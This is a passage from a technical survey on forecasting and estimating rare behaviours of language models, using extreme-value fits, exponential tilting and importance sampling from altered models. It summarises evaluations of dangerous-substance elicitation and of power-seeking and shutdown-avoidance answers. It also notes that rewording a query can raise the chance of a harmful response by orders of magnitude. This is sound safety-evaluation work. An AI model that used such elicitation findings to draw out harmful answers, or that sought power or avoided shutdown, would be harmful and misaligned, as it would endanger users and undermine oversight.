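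*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that a single coordinate of the input to one feed-forward block controls whether a token develops massive activations. The coordinate's location is fixed for each model. When its value is large enough (or, in some models, small enough), the block's output approaches a quadratic function that combines a few columns of the block's output matrix. Those columns already have a few very large entries, the pattern characteristic of massive activations.

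Quadratic growth alone does not produce a heavy tail, as the product of two Gaussian variables showed. Whether this mechanism produces one therefore also depends on its inputs, specifically on how often the controlling coordinate takes unusual values earlier in the network.

Sun and colleagues also trained models whose attention layers include extra learned vectors that serve as explicit constants. These models did not develop massive activations, which supports the researchers' view that ordinary models use the large values as constants.

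### Three types of extremes

Forecasts of rare behaviour can avoid activations altogether and extrapolate from the largest values observed in a test. They rely on extreme-value theory, which describes the maximum of a large sample. If the maximum of n independent draws has a limiting distribution after suitable shifting and rescaling, it must be one of three types:

- **Bounded:** the variable has a finite upper limit, and the tail probability falls like a power of the distance to that limit.
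- **Gumbel:** above any high level, the tail looks roughly exponential. Gaussian, exponential, lognormal and all Weibull tails are of this type.
- **Fréchet:** the tail is regularly varying, as for Pareto and Lévy variables.

The Gumbel type includes both light-tailed and heavy-tailed variables. Lognormal variables and Weibull variables with β < 1 are among the heavy-tailed ones, so a good Gumbel fit does not show that a tail is light.

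### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this theory to predict what a model will do over many more queries than its developers can test. For each query they compute an elicitation probability p, the probability that a sampled response shows a given behaviour. They then transform it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

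A probability can't exceed 1, but the score has no upper limit. It is −3.0 for p = 10⁻⁹, 0.37 for p = 0.5 and 2.25 for p = 0.9.

They assume that the highest scores have a Gumbel-type tail, and motivate this by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models. In practice they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log P(ψ > x) = b − ax.

The line implies that −log Q(n) is proportional to n^(−1/a), where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Suppose the top 1% of queries begin at 10⁻¹² and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁹. This tenfold increase in n multiplies −log₁₀ Q(n) by 9/12 = 0.75. Two more tenfold increases give 9 × 0.75² ≈ 5.1, so the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is about 10⁻⁵.

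This extrapolation assumes that the tail's slope stays constant. A Gumbel-type tail is approximately exponential near each high level, but its slope may change from one level to another. For a Gaussian variable, a line through the values exceeded with probabilities 10⁻² and 10⁻³ predicts 4.62 for 10⁻⁵, while the correct value is 4.26. The fit is also noisy, because ten values determine the slope only to within about a third even if the tail is exactly exponential.

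The tail type also depends on the transform, so all three types can describe the same behaviour of the same model. If ψ has an exponential tail with rate a, then 1/(−log p) has a power-law tail with index a, and p has a bounded tail that ends at 1.

### Forecast errors

The main test used 19 topics concerning dangerous substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries per topic, and Jones and colleagues computed each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it would produce a fixed target answer. They split the queries into small evaluation sets and larger simulated deployments, and forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment. For comparison, they used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a Gaussian to all the scores in the evaluation set. The table gives the mean absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

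| Method | Evaluation queries | 10,000 deployed | 30,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel tail | 100 | 2.15 | 2.14 | 2.20 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Gumbel tail | 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.21 |
| Log-normal | 100 | 2.10 | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 2.77 |
| Log-normal | 1,000 | 2.03 | 2.28 | 2.26 | 2.43 | 2.51 |

With 1,000 evaluation queries, the Gumbel-tail forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of about 20. Over all settings, 72% of the forecasts are within a factor of ten. The improvement at 90,000 deployment queries is probably noise, because for deployments of 50,000 or more, the 100,000 queries are only enough for one evaluation set and one deployment per topic and model.

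The two methods differ much more when the task is to forecast how many queries exceed a given probability. Jones and colleagues tested this using the probability of a single revealing keyword. As the evaluation set grows from 100 to 1,000 queries, the Gumbel-tail method's average error falls from 0.84 to 0.76 powers of ten, but the log-normal method's error rises from 3.31 to 4.04. Additional data mostly improve the fit to ordinary queries, which evidently predict the extreme ones poorly.

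Other tests gave smaller errors. In one, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 90,000 system prompts. The average error for the highest probability was 0.06, or about 14%, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. But when Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods performed similarly. In another test, they estimated the elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling instead of computing them from one fixed answer, and the error was 0.17.

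They also forecast the probability that at least one response in a deployment gives the target answer. This probability can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the answer. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the forecast error rises only from 1.14 to 1.36 as the deployment grows from 10,000 to 500,000 queries. Under the fitted line in the worked example above, a few of the riskiest queries contribute most of the expected total until the highest probabilities reach about 3 × 10⁻⁴, after which many moderately risky queries contribute more.

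### What the forecasts imply about the tail

For a single token, the score can be calculated directly from the logits. Let s be the token's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. When one of those other logits is much larger than the rest, s is close to the margin. The token's probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The score is approximately s when s is large and positive, and approximately −log|s| when s is far below zero. The forecasts therefore test the upper tail of the margin directly only when the token is likely.

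An example shows how little a successful forecast reveals. Suppose s exceeds −3 for 1% of queries and −1.5 for 0.1%, so that p is 0.05 and 0.18 at those points. A line through the two scores predicts that p exceeds 0.5 for 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ of queries. The true fraction depends on how the tail of s continues:

| Tail of s | True fraction with p above 0.5 | True value divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 |
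| Exponential | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 |
| Power law (index 8, measured from the Gaussian's mean) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 |

The keyword test is compatible with all three tails because its average error is 0.76 powers of ten, a factor of 5.8. The failure of the log-normal method doesn't determine which tail is correct either. It shows that the highest scores do not follow the Gaussian that fits the centre, but a small group of unusually risky queries could cause this even if the scores within each group were Gaussian.

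In the main test, the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability only 34% of the time. The paper compares this with 50%, but the method forecasts the level that one query in n exceeds, and the highest of n queries exceeds that level 63% of the time. The right comparison is therefore 63%, and the forecasts are more biased upwards than the paper's comparison suggests. Jones and colleagues also report that in a related task the overestimates grow as the forecasts extrapolate further.

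If log p had an exponential or heavier upper tail while p was still small, a straight line in the scores would predict values that are too low. Frequent overestimates therefore suggest a lighter tail, but only weakly, because the fitting procedure also tends to produce overestimates. Random scatter in the ten highest scores tends to flatten the line, and a flatter line predicts higher extremes.

The tests covered deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation set, with queries from the same source. A new kind of query could change the tail in ways that the ten highest scores don't reflect.

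### Tilting whole completions

Two studies from 2026 keep the prompt fixed and examine the tail over sampled completions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies exponential tilting to TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on children's stories. The tilting multiplies each completion's probability by exp(θφ), where φ is either the completion's log-probability or an index of how difficult it is to read.

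The tilted distribution cannot be sampled directly, so the method uses a random walk. Each step cuts the current completion at a random point, has the model generate a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to the change in φ. The method increases the tilt in stages and combines the samples from all the stages by importance sampling.

For each quantity, they compared this method with 4.2 million ordinary completions, generating about 400 million tokens with each method. Tilting could estimate densities several orders of magnitude lower and gave much narrower relative confidence intervals in the tails. They do not report how many samples it saves. Doubling the length of the random walks changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%, so those estimates are probably accurate only to an order of magnitude. Both distributions were strongly non-Gaussian.

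As with the capped Lévy terms, tilting a heavy-tailed quantity with a distant upper limit can fail abruptly when the samples jump from ordinary values to the limit. Dorman and colleagues checked how much the distributions at neighbouring tilts overlapped and found enough overlap to combine them. They therefore report no such jump in the range they used.

The random walks often became stuck in repetitive completions when the tilt towards unreadable text was strong. One completion repeated the same syllable more than 50 times. The readability index depends on average word length, so a single very long "word" can dominate it. For example, adding one word of 100 letters to five sentences of ten four-letter words raises the index from 2.4 to 11.4. Once the model has begun such a repetition, it also assigns a high probability to each further repetition. A new ending usually lacks the long word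 and has a much lower index, so the random walk rejects it.

To reduce the problem, Dorman and colleagues capped the index at 15 and discarded samples from tilts at which parallel random walks disagreed. The sticking resembles a single big jump because one word supplies most of the excess, but that word grows through many dependent tokens, so the theorems for independent heavy-tailed terms do not apply.

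### Sampling from altered models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a particular query. It uses importance sampling, drawing responses from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones more often.

Testing one response per query can miss harmful behavior that repeated sampling finds. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 test queries. With 10,000 random samples per query, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the queries.

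Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. If 500 samples are as accurate as 10,000 plain ones at that probability, the relative error per sample is about 22, compared with 100 for plain sampling. This saving is useful, but tilting did far better on Gaussian sums, with a relative error of about 2.5 at 10⁻⁸.

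Their reference values are also limited. If a query has a 10⁻⁴ probability of producing a harmful response, 10,000 samples contain one such response on average, and for 37% of these queries they contain none. Their comparison leaves out queries with no harmful response in the reference run, which biases the remaining reference values upwards. Some estimates are also far too small for this check to confirm, and the smallest reported example is 5.0 × 10⁻¹². Such a value could be correct, or the altered model could have missed the harmful responses that the original model is most likely to give.

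*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains this risk in terms of coverage. The altered model must make the event more frequent while keeping the different ways of producing it in roughly their original proportions, because a way that the model rarely samples receives a very large weight when it does appear.

Angell and colleagues reduce the mismatch by mixing the altered model with the original at every token. If the original has share α, the weight of a completion with T tokens cannot exceed α^(−T). This bound guarantees a finite variance, but it is about 10³⁰ when α = 0.5 and T = 100. They also note that a stronger alteration produces harmful responses more often but may move the distribution further from the original. They choose the strength with a preliminary simulation, and in their tests the chosen setting had the lowest error for every model. This trade-off is gradual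 and does not indicate a sudden jump between ordinary and extreme outputs.

Variation between queries mattered at least as much as the tail for any one query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Some estimates changed by several orders of magnitude, in one case from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. An accurate probability for one wording may therefore be of little use in predicting how the model responds to the same request worded differently.

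*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* samples only from the original model, which avoids the coverage problem of sampling from an altered one. The method periodically uses the model's internal activations to judge which partial responses look more likely to lead to the event, and shifts the sampling budget towards them. In safety-related tests on small and large models, it was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. It can still miss a route to the event if the activations give no early sign of that route.
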